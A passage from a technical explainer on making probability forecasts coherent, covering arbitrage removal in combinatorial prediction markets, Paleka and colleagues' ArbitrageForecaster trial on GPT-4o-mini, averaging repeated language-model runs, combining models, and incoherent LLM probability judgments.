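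Averaging reduced the absolute error of random numbers by a comparable amount, so Mandel and colleagues attribute most of its effect to noise cancelling out. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts did have some information to pool. Still, ignoring the attributes and using the population shares as estimates would have worked almost as well as combining all 50 analysts' estimates.

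Coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this is because the task supplied all the relevant information. On general-knowledge questions, an incoherent answer may be a sign that someone doesn't know the subject, but here everyone had the same facts.

Dividing by the sum gave a lower error than projection, 0.13 against 0.15. The experiment used only one set of correct probabilities, so it can't show which repair is better in general. The projection theorem can't show this either, because it concerns squared error. If the true probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and someone answers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, projection gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The total squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.06, but the total absolute error rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

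### Removing arbitrage from linked contracts

Prediction markets face the same problem, because their contracts work like de Finetti's $1 tickets and each price serves as a forecast. In *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) give the example of Intrade, an Irish market that ran related contracts independently. Its rules allowed "Romney to sweep the first five primaries" to cost more than "Romney to win Iowa", even though Iowa was one of the five.

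Their design uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. A common pricing formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, charges

b ln(p e^(s/b) + 1 − p)

for s tickets on an event whose current price is p. The price rises as people buy, and a larger b makes it rise more slowly. Running a separate formula for each small group of contracts is fast, but it lets the groups drift out of line with each other. After each trade, the program therefore looks for violations of known relations. When it finds one, it makes the arbitrage trade itself, which pushes the prices back towards coherence. The profit from these trades reduces the most that the market maker can lose.

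Suppose the two election contracts have separate markets with b = 1, and prices of 0.40 for the 1% ticket and 0.50 for the 5% ticket. The program buys 0.203 of a 1% ticket for 8.6 cents and sells the same amount of the 5% ticket for 9.6 cents. This moves both prices to 0.4495 and guarantees a profit of at least one cent. The trade carries out the projection for the logarithmic score from the previous section. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* gives the general result that the largest guaranteed profit equals the matching distance from the current prices to the coherent set, and that the trade that earns it moves the prices to their projection.

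Dudík and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with the 2008 election survey. Each simulated trader represented one survey forecast and had a fixed budget, buying until the price matched the forecast or the money ran out. Contracts on individual states started at prices based on polls from five months before the election. At all but the smallest budgets, the final prices were clearly more accurate than those of independent markets, both for a ten-state subset of 33,147 forecasts and for the full set of 365,997.

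On the ten-state data, the researchers could also run a market that tracked all 1,024 combinations of results and so was always fully coherent. The partly coherent design beat it on the Brier score and was competitive on the logarithmic score, so coherence alone cannot explain the result. Dudík and colleagues explain that when a trader with a large budget pushed one price to an extreme, arbitrage removal pulled it back into line with related prices, whereas in the other markets it stayed there until later traders corrected it. All the outcomes came from a single election, and state results tend to move together, so the test contains much less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

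*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2013) describes a later, live use of the same approach in WiseQ, a play-money market where 437 people made 3,137 trades between September and November 2012. For most of that time, WiseQ's forecasts of the presidential race in each state had a better logarithmic score than those of PredictWise, which combined polls, other prediction markets and a statistical model. Its Senate forecasts were slightly worse. WiseQ had a larger advantage on pairs of states, where the researchers derived PredictWise's joint probabilities with simple rules, such as treating the two results as independent. These comparisons mix the effects of traders' information, the starting prices and arbitrage removal, so they don't show how much coherence contributed.

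A test on college basketball comes closer to isolating it. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* replayed about 88,000 trades from a market on the 2010 men's tournament, whose 63 games had 2⁶³ possible combinations of results. Some connections between contracts were easy to overlook. For example, Duke and Cornell could meet only in the semifinals, so at most one could reach the final. If separate markets priced their chances of reaching it at 0.60 and 0.50, each price would look reasonable, but the two would be incoherent because they sum to more than 1.

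The replay compared full projection with the earlier design, which checks only a chosen list of relations. Full projection produced more accurate prices once enough games had finished for the calculation to run quickly. Before that, working out which contracts the completed games had already decided improved prices somewhat. Since both designs received the same trades, this is good evidence that removing the remaining arbitrage made the market's forecasts more accurate.

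### What carries over to language models

Coherence repair carries over most directly to language models because it needs only the forecasts and the relations between them. Like GPT-5.1, the analysts made larger errors on partitions with several members than on negation pairs. When a forecaster's probabilities consistently add up to too much, repair can correct an error that averaging will not remove.

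Averaging is likely to help less, because repeated runs of one model share their training and most of their mistakes. Suppose n forecasts have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If ten people's forecast errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance to 0.28σ². For ten runs of a model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 0.82σ², and no number of runs could bring it below 0.8σ². These correlations are illustrative, but a similar limit applies to any ensemble whose members' errors are positively correlated.

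Coherence weighting probably loses even more. It works by finding the people who know the subject, but runs of the same model all have the same knowledge. One run may be more coherent than another because of a better search or by chance. Weighting different models is closer to the human case, and in the survey of fifteen models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. But a model's past forecasts measure its accuracy more directly, so coherence would be most useful as a weight when no such record exists.

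The market results depend on traders bringing different information, which spreads to related prices when arbitrage is removed. Similarly, if separate runs of a language model find different evidence, as in Yuan and colleagues' election example, projection can let each run influence the other's forecast.

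## Betting related forecasts against each other

Prediction-market designers used trades to remove arbitrage from the prices traders had set. Paleka and colleagues apply the same kind of trade to a language model, treating its forecasts for a group of related questions as opening prices. A simulated bettor makes the trade with the largest guaranteed profit, and the prices after the trade become the corrected forecasts. The profit measures how incoherent the original forecasts were. Paleka and colleagues released the work in December 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

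### The trade with the largest guaranteed profit

The bettor trades with the logarithmic market maker described in the previous section, with b = 1. Suppose the price of event i starts at fᵢ and the bettor moves it to pᵢ. The bettor's profit on that event is

ln(pᵢ / fᵢ) if the event happens, and ln((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) if it does not.

The logarithmic score improves by the same amount when pᵢ replaces fᵢ. A trade that makes money in every possible outcome therefore produces forecasts with a better total logarithmic score in every possible outcome. The bettor chooses the new prices that maximize total profit in the worst outcome. For relations without conditional forecasts, these prices are the projection for the logarithmic score.

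The paraphrase relation is the easiest to work through. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 in one wording and 0.40 in another. The bettor should move both to a single price p, since any remaining difference would leave some profit uncollected. The total profit is then

2 ln p − ln(0.70 × 0.40) if the event happens, and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(0.30 × 0.60) if it does not.

The first expression is positive when p is above 0.529, and the second when p is below 0.576, so any price between those two values guarantees a profit. Raising p increases the first expression and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal, at p = 0.555.

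| Result | Profit from raising 0.40 to 0.555 | Profit from lowering 0.70 to 0.555 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.327 | −0.232 | 0.095 |
| Event does not happen | −0.299 | 0.394 | 0.095 |

For any two forecasts f₁ and f₂ of the same event, setting the two profits equal and rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ½ [ln(f₁ / (1 − f₁)) + ln(f₂ / (1 − f₂))].

The quantity ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p, so the corrected forecast is the average of the two originals on the log-odds scale. With more than two wordings, it is the average of all their log-odds. Substituting p back in gives the guaranteed profit for two wordings:

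−2 ln[√(f₁f₂) + √((1 − f₁)(1 − f₂))].

The ordinary average of 0.70 and 0.40 is 0.55, so the method makes almost no difference here. It matters more when one forecast is extreme. The log-odds average of 0.50 and 0.99 is 0.909, compared with an ordinary average of 0.745. This helps if the near-certainty is justified and hurts otherwise. A forecast of exactly 0 for one wording makes the corrected forecast 0, even if the forecast for the other wording is 0.50.

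The same derivation covers negation, because a forecast of g for "not A" implies a forecast of 1 − g for A. The bettor can therefore treat f and 1 − g as two forecasts of the same event. If the model gives A a probability of 0.50 and "not A" 0.60, the two forecasts for A are 0.50 and 0.40, as in the election example. The trade again moves the forecast for A to 0.4495 and guarantees a profit of 0.010, which is the threshold for counting a failure.

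This measure gives a violation of the same size more weight when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for "not A" also miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, but they yield a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason. Earlier consistency tests treated the two pairs as equally bad, even though raising the forecast for A from 0.89 to 0.99 cuts the implied chance of A not happening from 11% to 1%.

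The profits are not comparable with those of Andrews and Sarkar, whose bettor trades at fixed prices with capped stakes. Under their rules, the (0.50, 0.60) negation pair yields a profit of 0.05. With a market maker, each purchase raises the price of the next, so the profit from a small violation grows roughly with the square of its size.

### Conditional forecasts

For the conditional-probability relation, coherence requires ab = c, where a, b and c are the model's forecasts for A, "B given A" and "A and B". There are three possible outcomes: A and B both happen, A happens without B, or A doesn't happen. If A doesn't happen, the market cancels all bets on "B given A", as under de Finetti's rule.

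The bettor moves the three prices to p, q and pq, which satisfy the relation by construction, and again sets the profits equal across outcomes. Solving the resulting equations gives

q = 1 / (1 + √(T / (S + 1))) and pq = 1 / (1 + √(T(S + 1))),

where S = (1 − a) / (a(1 − b)) and T = (1 − b)(1 − c) / (bc). Dividing pq by q gives p.

Paleka and colleagues point out that averaging the model's forecast for A with c / b, the forecast implied by the other two, doesn't work. Take forecasts of 0.50 for A, 0.50 for "B given A" and 0.16 for "A and B". The implied forecast for A is 0.32, and averaging its log-odds with those of 0.50 gives 0.407. The most profitable trade moves A only to 0.468, because it also lowers "B given A" to 0.431 and raises "A and B" to 0.201. The implied forecast can also exceed 1, which isn't a valid probability. For example, it is 1.2 if c is 0.60 and b is 0.50.

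The corrected forecast for "A and B" is a simple log-odds average of the model's direct forecast, c, and its indirect forecast, the product ab. The guaranteed profit has the same form as in the paraphrase case, with ab and c in place of f₁ and f₂, so it is positive whenever ab and c differ.

This gives the betting method an advantage over ordinary projection. Moving the same three forecasts to the nearest coherent vector by squared distance increased the penalty when A happened without B, whereas the bettor's trade improves the total logarithmic score by 0.0126 in each of the three outcomes. The trade does this because it maximises the worst-case gain instead of minimising a distance.

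Most of the other relations have no convenient formula, so Paleka and colleagues solve them numerically. Their program starts from the model's forecasts and gradually changes the prices so that the bettor's profit rises at the same rate in every possible outcome. It stops when this is no longer possible.

### Turning the trade into a forecaster

A user with a single target question has no group of forecasts to correct. ArbitrageForecaster, the system that Paleka and colleagues built, creates one:

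1. It asks the base forecaster the target question and gives the answer a weight of 1.
2. It takes the first relation on a list, such as negation, and has a language model write the other questions that the relation needs.
3. It asks the base forecaster each of those questions separately.
4. It finds the most profitable guaranteed trade for the group. The current forecast for the target question counts at its accumulated weight, and each new forecast counts at a weight of 1.
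5. It keeps the corrected forecast for the target question, discards the others, and adds the number of new questions to the target's weight.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for each remaining relation and returns the final forecast.

The weights stop later relations from counting too much. Suppose the model gives the target question 0.70, its negation 0.60 and a paraphrase 0.50. The negation step averages 0.70 with the implied 0.40 in log-odds to get 0.555, which carries a weight of 2. The paraphrase step then averages 0.555 and 0.50 in log-odds, with weights of 2 and 1, to get 0.537. This equals the unweighted log-odds average of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50. Without the weights, the result would be 0.528, and the paraphrase would count for as much as the first two answers together.

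Because step 5 discards the other corrected forecasts, the improvement that the theorem guarantees for the whole group may not reach the target question.

### Why the corrected forecasts can still be incoherent

ArbitrageForecaster makes the forecasts within each group coherent, but it builds a new group for every question a user asks. Paleka and colleagues give an example with three questions, where the second paraphrases the first and the third paraphrases the second. Suppose the base forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. For the first question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.50 with 0.60 and returns about 0.55. For the second, it combines 0.60 with 0.70 and returns about 0.65. A user who asks both questions still gets two different probabilities for the same event.

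Negation should cause less trouble, because negating a question twice usually produces nearly the original wording. The system then works from nearly the same pair of questions whichever one the user asks.

One remedy is to apply ArbitrageForecaster repeatedly, using each version as the base forecaster for the next. The number of layers is the depth, and depth 0 is the original model. For paraphrases, the log-odds of a depth-r forecast are a weighted average of the original model's log-odds for the question and its next r rewordings. The weights are the binomial coefficients divided by 2ʳ, so at depth 2 they are ¼, ½ and ¼. In the example above, the depth-2 forecast for the first question is 0.602. As the depth increases, forecasts for neighbouring questions average more of the same log-odds, so they tend to move closer together.

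Paleka and colleagues prove that this process can reach coherence, but under strong assumptions. The system must generate the same related questions every time it sees a given question, and the forecast for every question must settle at a value strictly between 0 and 1 as the depth increases. The guaranteed profit on the corrected relation then falls to zero, because the profit at one depth depends only on how far the forecasts move at the next.

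The theorem assumes convergence without giving conditions for it. For paraphrases, Paleka and colleagues show that it is enough for the base forecaster's log-odds to converge along the sequence of rewordings. This condition is not necessary. If the paraphrasing model alternates between two wordings, with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.40, the log-odds never converge, yet both corrected forecasts are 0.555 at depth 1.

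The assumption about question generation is also restrictive. The system can derive the related question from the target alone only for negation and paraphrase; all other relations need additional material. For expected evidence, the system has to find a second event B that bears on A, and there are many possible choices. Applying conditional relations repeatedly also fails, because it soon produces questions of the form "A given (B given C)", which have no meaning in ordinary probability theory.

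### What the method costs

Applying all ten relations once takes at least 49 calls to a language model for each target question. By the paper's formula, 21 of these are forecasts and 28 generate related questions. At depth r the total grows to 49ʳ, which is about 5.8 million calls at depth 4. Paleka and colleagues estimated that each question would cost roughly $0.02 at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4 with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

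This count assumes a new call for every question, even a repeated one. For a single relation with fixed question generation, storing the answers would avoid most of the calls. For example, the paraphrase formula at depth 4 uses only five different questions, however many times the nested procedure repeats them. Relations that generate new questions at every step leave far fewer answers to reuse.

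### The trial on GPT-4o-mini

Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tested only four versions of the method on one base forecaster, GPT-4o-mini, which they instructed to reply with only a probability. One version corrected only negation, another only paraphrase, and a third corrected negation and then paraphrase. They ran these three at depths 1 to 4. The fourth used expected evidence, for which nesting makes no sense, so they applied the correction up to four times in a row with a new event B each time.

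The table gives results for questions generated from news articles in the summer of 2024. "Profit" is the mean guaranteed profit against the market maker on the named relation. The columns show the depth, or the number of corrections for expected evidence.

| Relation corrected | Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Negation profit | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
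| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | Paraphrase profit | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | Negation profit | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| | Paraphrase profit | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
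| Expected evidence | Expected-evidence profit | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.173 |

Every version made the model more coherent on the relation it corrected. Coherence improved most on negation, where the mean profit fell by a factor of nine and the share of failing pairs dropped from 43% to 9%. It improved least on expected evidence, by a factor of about two. This fits the argument about question generation, since negation nearly always leads back to the same pair and expected evidence rarely does. Correcting paraphrases after negation didn't undo the earlier gains.

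Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method brings no reliable gain in accuracy. Brier scores improved by about 0.01 when the system corrected paraphrases or expected evidence, but worsened by about 0.016 when it corrected negation, with or without paraphrases. The version that corrected both negation and paraphrases is the strongest evidence against expecting coherence to produce accuracy. With each extra layer, its forecasts became more coherent on both relations or stayed level within rounding, while the Brier score rose steadily from 0.188 to 0.202.

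The negation correction most likely made forecasts worse because GPT-4o-mini forecast negated questions less well. To explain this if the correction were an ordinary average, the forecasts from the negated questions would need a Brier score of at least 0.223, since an average of two forecasts can't score worse than the mean of their scores. The log-odds average behaves similarly unless forecasts are extreme. GPT-5.1 also did worse on negated questions in the later test by Yuan and colleagues.

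The gains from the other two versions may have little to do with coherence. Correcting a paraphrase means averaging two answers to the same question, and averaging often reduces error on its own. Expected evidence also uses several other forecasts that bear on the target. The trial didn't compare these versions with having the model answer the original question an equal number of times, so it can't show whether the gains came from coherence, averaging or the additional forecasts. Paleka and colleagues suggest another comparison for expected evidence, in which the model considers the related questions in its written reasoning before it answers.

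### Effects on relations the system did not correct

The researchers also measured held-out relations, which a given version did not correct. The next table compares the original model's mean profit with the profit after four rounds of each version. A dagger marks the relations that the version corrected.

| Relation tested | Original model | Negation | Paraphrase | Both | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
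| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004† | 0.024 | 0.003† | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002† | 0.001† | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007† |
| Nesting | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conjunction | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten relations | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

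Correcting negation made the model less coherent overall. The profit on the conditional-probability relation doubled, and the share of conjunction groups that failed rose from 20% to 65%.

For example, suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.40, "B given A" 0.50 and "A and B" 0.20. These forecasts are coherent because 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The model's forecasts for the negations of the first two are consistent with them, but it gives "not both A and B" only 0.60, which implies 0.40 for "A and B". Correcting each forecast against its own negation leaves the first two unchanged but raises the third to 0.29, so the three are no longer coherent. Correcting all six forecasts together would avoid this, but would require more questions for every target.

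Expected evidence did much better, with a lower mean profit on all nine held-out relations after four corrections. Paleka and colleagues had predicted that this version would help on all relations, but they don't count the result as clear evidence for their prediction. Some caution is justified because the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so the lower mean profit came from shrinking the largest violations, not from fixing more pairs. Averaging also tends to pull extreme forecasts towards the middle, where the market-maker measure penalizes violations less.

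These results come from a small 2024 model that answered without written reasoning, and the tables include no confidence intervals for the changes in Brier score. They show that removing arbitrage from a few relations can fail to improve accuracy, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a current system that searches the web.

### Why more coherent forecasters can still be more accurate

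The trial may seem to conflict with the same paper's finding that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Of the ten relations, the conditional-probability relation has the highest correlation with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites (0.92) and the second highest on news questions (0.71).

These correlations come from few forecasters, fourteen on the first set and twelve on the second, and several are the same model with and without written reasoning. If the twelve were independent, a rough 95% interval around 0.71 would run from 0.23 to 0.91. The correlations also depend on how violations are measured. Paleka and colleagues also used a statistical measure of how surprising a violation would be if each forecast were a true probability plus sampling error. For expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.20 for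 the betting profit and 0.77 for the statistical measure. With all ten relations combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.85, respectively.

The correlation was measured across different forecasters, whereas the trial changed one forecaster's answers. Correcting a weak model's incoherence leaves its other errors in place.

To see how large the remainder can be, suppose a model's error on a question has two independent parts. One part, such as an overestimate of a candidate's chances, is shared by a question and its negation, so the two forecasts still sum to 1. The other part is specific to each wording and causes the violation. Let the shared part have variance 0.040 in a weak model and 0.010 in a strong one, and the wording-specific part 0.010 and 0.0025 respectively.

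| Forecaster | Mean squared violation of negation | Mean squared error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Strong model | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| Weak model after averaging each negation pair | 0 | 0.045 |

Before correction, the strong model is both more coherent and more accurate than the weak one. Correction makes the weak model perfectly coherent on negation, which the strong model is not, but closes only about a seventh of the accuracy gap between them. If the weak model's forecasts for negated questions were much noisier than those for the original questions, correction could even make its original forecasts less accurate, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o-mini.

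The two findings also involve different relations. The trial did not correct the conditional-probability relation. On the news questions, the relations it did correct had correlations with the Brier score of −0.36 for negation, 0.13 for paraphrase and −0.11 for expected evidence, none of which suggests a large gain. Correcting the conditional-probability relation might help more, though its high correlation may only mean that it is harder to satisfy without understanding how events are connected. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to everything fails this test, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

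The correlation is still useful for evaluation. Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency tests from them, so researchers can compare forecasters years before the questions resolve. A high score on such a test is informative only if nobody has optimised the forecaster to pass it. ArbitrageForecaster shows that optimisation can easily break the correlation, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on the same measure could exploit it in the same way.

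### Later extensions

Andrews and Sarkar, who describe this paper as the closest work to their own, also applied their measure to distant events. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead. The mean profit under their betting rules was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, compared with 0.0021 for forecasts of the next day's return. They used the measure to evaluate forecasts and did not test whether correcting the forecasts improved accuracy.

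*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested a correction on a small language model's probabilities for factual claims instead of future events. It replaced each group of probabilities with the coherent set that minimised the largest change to any one probability, then counted how often the probabilities favoured the right answer. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrases. This is the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4o-mini, where correcting negation hurt and correcting paraphrases helped. The test covered only 412 claims, so the drop on paraphrases amounts to fewer than 14 answers and may be chance. But the gain on negation is larger, and together the two experiments suggest that whether correcting a relation helps depends on which of a particular model's answers happen to be better.

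A betting correction uses only the probabilities, such as 0.70 and 0.40, and not the evidence behind them, so it treats a well-researched forecast and a careless one alike. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that a repair should use the reasoning that supports each forecast.

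## Experiments with averaging runs and asking questions together

Projection and betting corrections adjust a single forecast per question after the model has produced it. A user can instead change how the model produces forecasts, by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers or by putting related questions into one prompt. Averaging is a natural benchmark for more elaborate corrections because it needs no list of logical relations and no generated questions.

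### What averaging removes

Suppose one run of a model gives the election pair (0.40, 0.50) and another gives (0.50, 0.40). The first run is incoherent, but the mean of the two, (0.45, 0.45), is coherent because their opposite gaps cancel.

The mean of several coherent vectors is always coherent, since the coherent set is convex. If some runs are incoherent, the mean of all the runs is no further from the coherent set than the runs are on average. This is because averaging the coherent vectors nearest to each run gives a coherent vector, and its distance from the mean of the runs is at most the runs' average distance from the coherent set. Andrews and Sarkar make the same argument for arbitrage profit. The argument doesn't cover conditional forecasts, whose coherent set isn't convex.

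Averaging improves accuracy for a separate reason. If n runs give forecasts p₁, …, pₙ with mean p̄, and y is the outcome, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵣ − y)² − average of (pᵣ − p̄)².

The Brier score of the mean forecast is therefore lower than the average score of the runs by exactly the variance of their forecasts, whatever the outcome. For example, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.50 score 0.49 and 0.25 if the event occurs, an average of 0.37, while their mean, 0.40, scores 0.36. This improvement is guaranteed on the target question itself, whereas projection guarantees an improvement only in the total over several questions. The best run may well still beat the mean.

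How far averaging reduces incoherence depends on whether the runs err in the same direction. Let dᵣ be a negation pair's sum minus 1 in run r. Over many runs, dᵣ has some mean B and some variance V. If the runs are independent, the mean of n runs has an expected squared violation of

B² + V/n.

B is the systematic part, which all runs share and averaging cannot reduce. The random part, V/n, is inversely proportional to the number of runs, n. The same formula holds for partitions.

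### Ten runs of GPT-5.1

Yuan and colleagues ran their GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on every question in their ForecastBench test, including the generated ones, and took the ordinary mean of the ten forecasts. The last column of the table shows the estimated result of an unlimited number of runs. This estimate comes from solving the formula above for B² and V, or the equivalent formula for the Brier score, and does not appear in their paper.

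| Measure | One run | Mean of ten runs | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, original questions | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 0.1406 |
| Negation, mean squared violation | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Partition, mean squared violation | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | 0.1711 |
| Nesting, mean violation | 0.0186 | 0.0086 | not estimated |

Averaging ten answers to each question removed noise, which made the forecasts more coherent and improved the Brier score by 6.57%. Asking related questions did not contribute to the accuracy gain, because each question's mean uses only its own ten answers.

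If the runs are independent, noise accounts for about 85% of the squared negation violation in a single run, but only about 24% of the squared partition violation. The rest is systematic. These shares are rough because they come from comparing one set of runs with the ten-run mean, but the difference between the two relations is large enough to matter. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would still leave a typical negation pair about 0.08 away from summing to 1, and a typical partition about 0.41 away.

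The formula doesn't apply to nesting violations, which are one-sided and not squared. If the noise is roughly normal and the long-run forecasts for each chain are in the right order, averaging ten runs should cut the violation by at least 68%. It fell by 53%, so the long-run forecasts for some chains are probably in the wrong order.

GPT-5.1 also appears to be much less consistent from run to run on negated questions. The Brier gain implies a run-to-run variance of about 0.011 for an original question. The variance of a negation pair's violation is about 0.040, which leaves about 0.029 for the negated question if the two sets of runs are independent. Noise would then account for about 70% of the gap in Brier score between original and negated questions (0.152 against 0.176). The model may occasionally overlook the word "not", which would produce this pattern, but this is a guess.

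Averaging ten runs achieves most of the possible gain from averaging here, since adding infinitely more runs would improve the Brier score by only about another 0.001. A user with more computation available would do better to use it for something other than more runs.

### When repeated runs barely differ

Averaging helped GPT-OSS-120B much less. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers to each of their stock-return questions before calculating the arbitrage profit, and found only modest gains. All five answers were identical on 95% of the questions, so there was little noise to remove. The answers were this consistent even though the model sampled its words at random (at a temperature of 1).

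The contrast is most likely due to search, since each GPT-5.1 run gathered its own evidence from the web, whereas every GPT-OSS-120B run read the same sixty returns. The models and questions also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this. A few trial runs are a cheap way to find out which case applies before paying for ten.

Identical answers to a repeated prompt also don't mean that the model would give the same forecast if the prompt were worded differently. When Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant note to the prompt, incoherence usually rose, sometimes by an order of magnitude. One of the two most damaging notes gave the requester's gut estimate of around 70%, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning made a significant difference. Repeating a prompt samples only the randomness in the model's output, so any effect of the wording remains in every run. Averaging over different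 wordings could cancel part of that effect, which may be why correcting paraphrases helped GPT-4o-mini in the trial of betting corrections.

### Combining different models

Different models should share fewer mistakes than runs of one model, so averaging across models can remove some errors that are systematic within each. But much of the evidence cited for ensembles concerns repeated runs. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which several agents research the same question independently. On one ForecastBench question set, the mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. On a larger set of prediction-market questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs, which is consistent with the V/n formula.

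In the same report, adding market prices gave the clearest gain from a different kind of forecaster. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A weighted average, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106. Including the less accurate AIA Forecaster improved on the market price alone because their errors differed. On easier market questions from ForecastBench, where the AIA Forecaster already beat the market (0.075 against 0.097), adding the price made the forecasts slightly worse.

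In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of language models. They took 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, and sorted them into 16 groups that had answered the same questions. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, and in all 16 it came within 5% of the strongest one's Brier score. There were about 70 weaker pairs per group on average, so a pair picked in advance might do less well. Adding more models did not consistently help. As a possible reason, Peng and colleagues cite earlier work by Aitchison and colleagues, who found that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can add more.

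These experiments measure accuracy. The coherence of the combined forecasts depends on the formula used to combine them, and some popular formulas can produce incoherent forecasts from coherent ones. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win. One model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and another gives 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Both forecasts are coherent. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which sum to 1, but averaging the log-odds and converting back to probabilities gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, which sum to 0.90.

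The median can be much worse. If a third model gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the median for every candidate is 0.10, and the three medians sum to 0.30.

| Way of combining coherent forecasts | Negation | Nesting | Partition of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with weights that sum to 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| Mean, with weights that do not sum to 1 | can break | kept | can break |
| Average of log-odds | kept | kept | can break |
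| Median | kept | kept | can break |

The weights must also be the same for every related question. If a system gives more weight to one model on the 1% question and to another on the 5% question, even a weighted mean can break nesting. The second row of the table matters because Peng and colleagues fit a separate non-negative weight for each model without requiring the weights to sum to 1. If the fitted weights sum to 1.1, combining coherent forecasts for a partition will produce forecasts that also sum to 1.1.

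Log-odds averaging also lacks the ordinary mean's accuracy guarantee. If the event in the earlier example doesn't happen, the forecasts of 0.50 and 0.99 have an average Brier score of 0.615. Their ordinary mean scores 0.555, but their log-odds average scores 0.826.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds may differ little in accuracy. Alur and colleagues tried both with a correction that moves the result away from 0.5 by multiplying its log-odds by √3. The Brier score was 0.1076 when they averaged probabilities and 0.1085 when they averaged log-odds, both better than the uncorrected mean's 0.1140. However, the correction can make coherent forecasts incoherent. For example, it would turn three forecasts of one third into three of 0.23, which sum to 0.69. A system that combines several models and needs coherent answers should therefore use the ordinary mean, or run a projection after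 all other adjustments.

### Why some incoherence survives averaging

An explanation for the systematic part comes from research on human judgment. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. For each pair, separate prompts asked for the probability of A, of B, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "B but not A". The researchers then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give exactly zero, for example

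p(A) + p(B but not A) − p(A or B).

The results followed a pattern also seen in people's answers. When a formula had as many plus signs as minus signs, the total averaged close to zero. One extra plus sign pushed the total above zero, and two pushed it further. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

The Bayesian sampler, a model of human judgment, explains this by supposing that the forecaster starts from a coherent probability θ but can't read it off directly. Instead, the forecaster imagines N cases, counts the x cases in which the event happens, and mixes that count with a mild prior belief that probabilities are near the middle. With a symmetric prior of strength β, the answer is (x + β)/(N + 2β). On average this equals

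(1 − 2s)θ + s, where s = β/(N + 2β).

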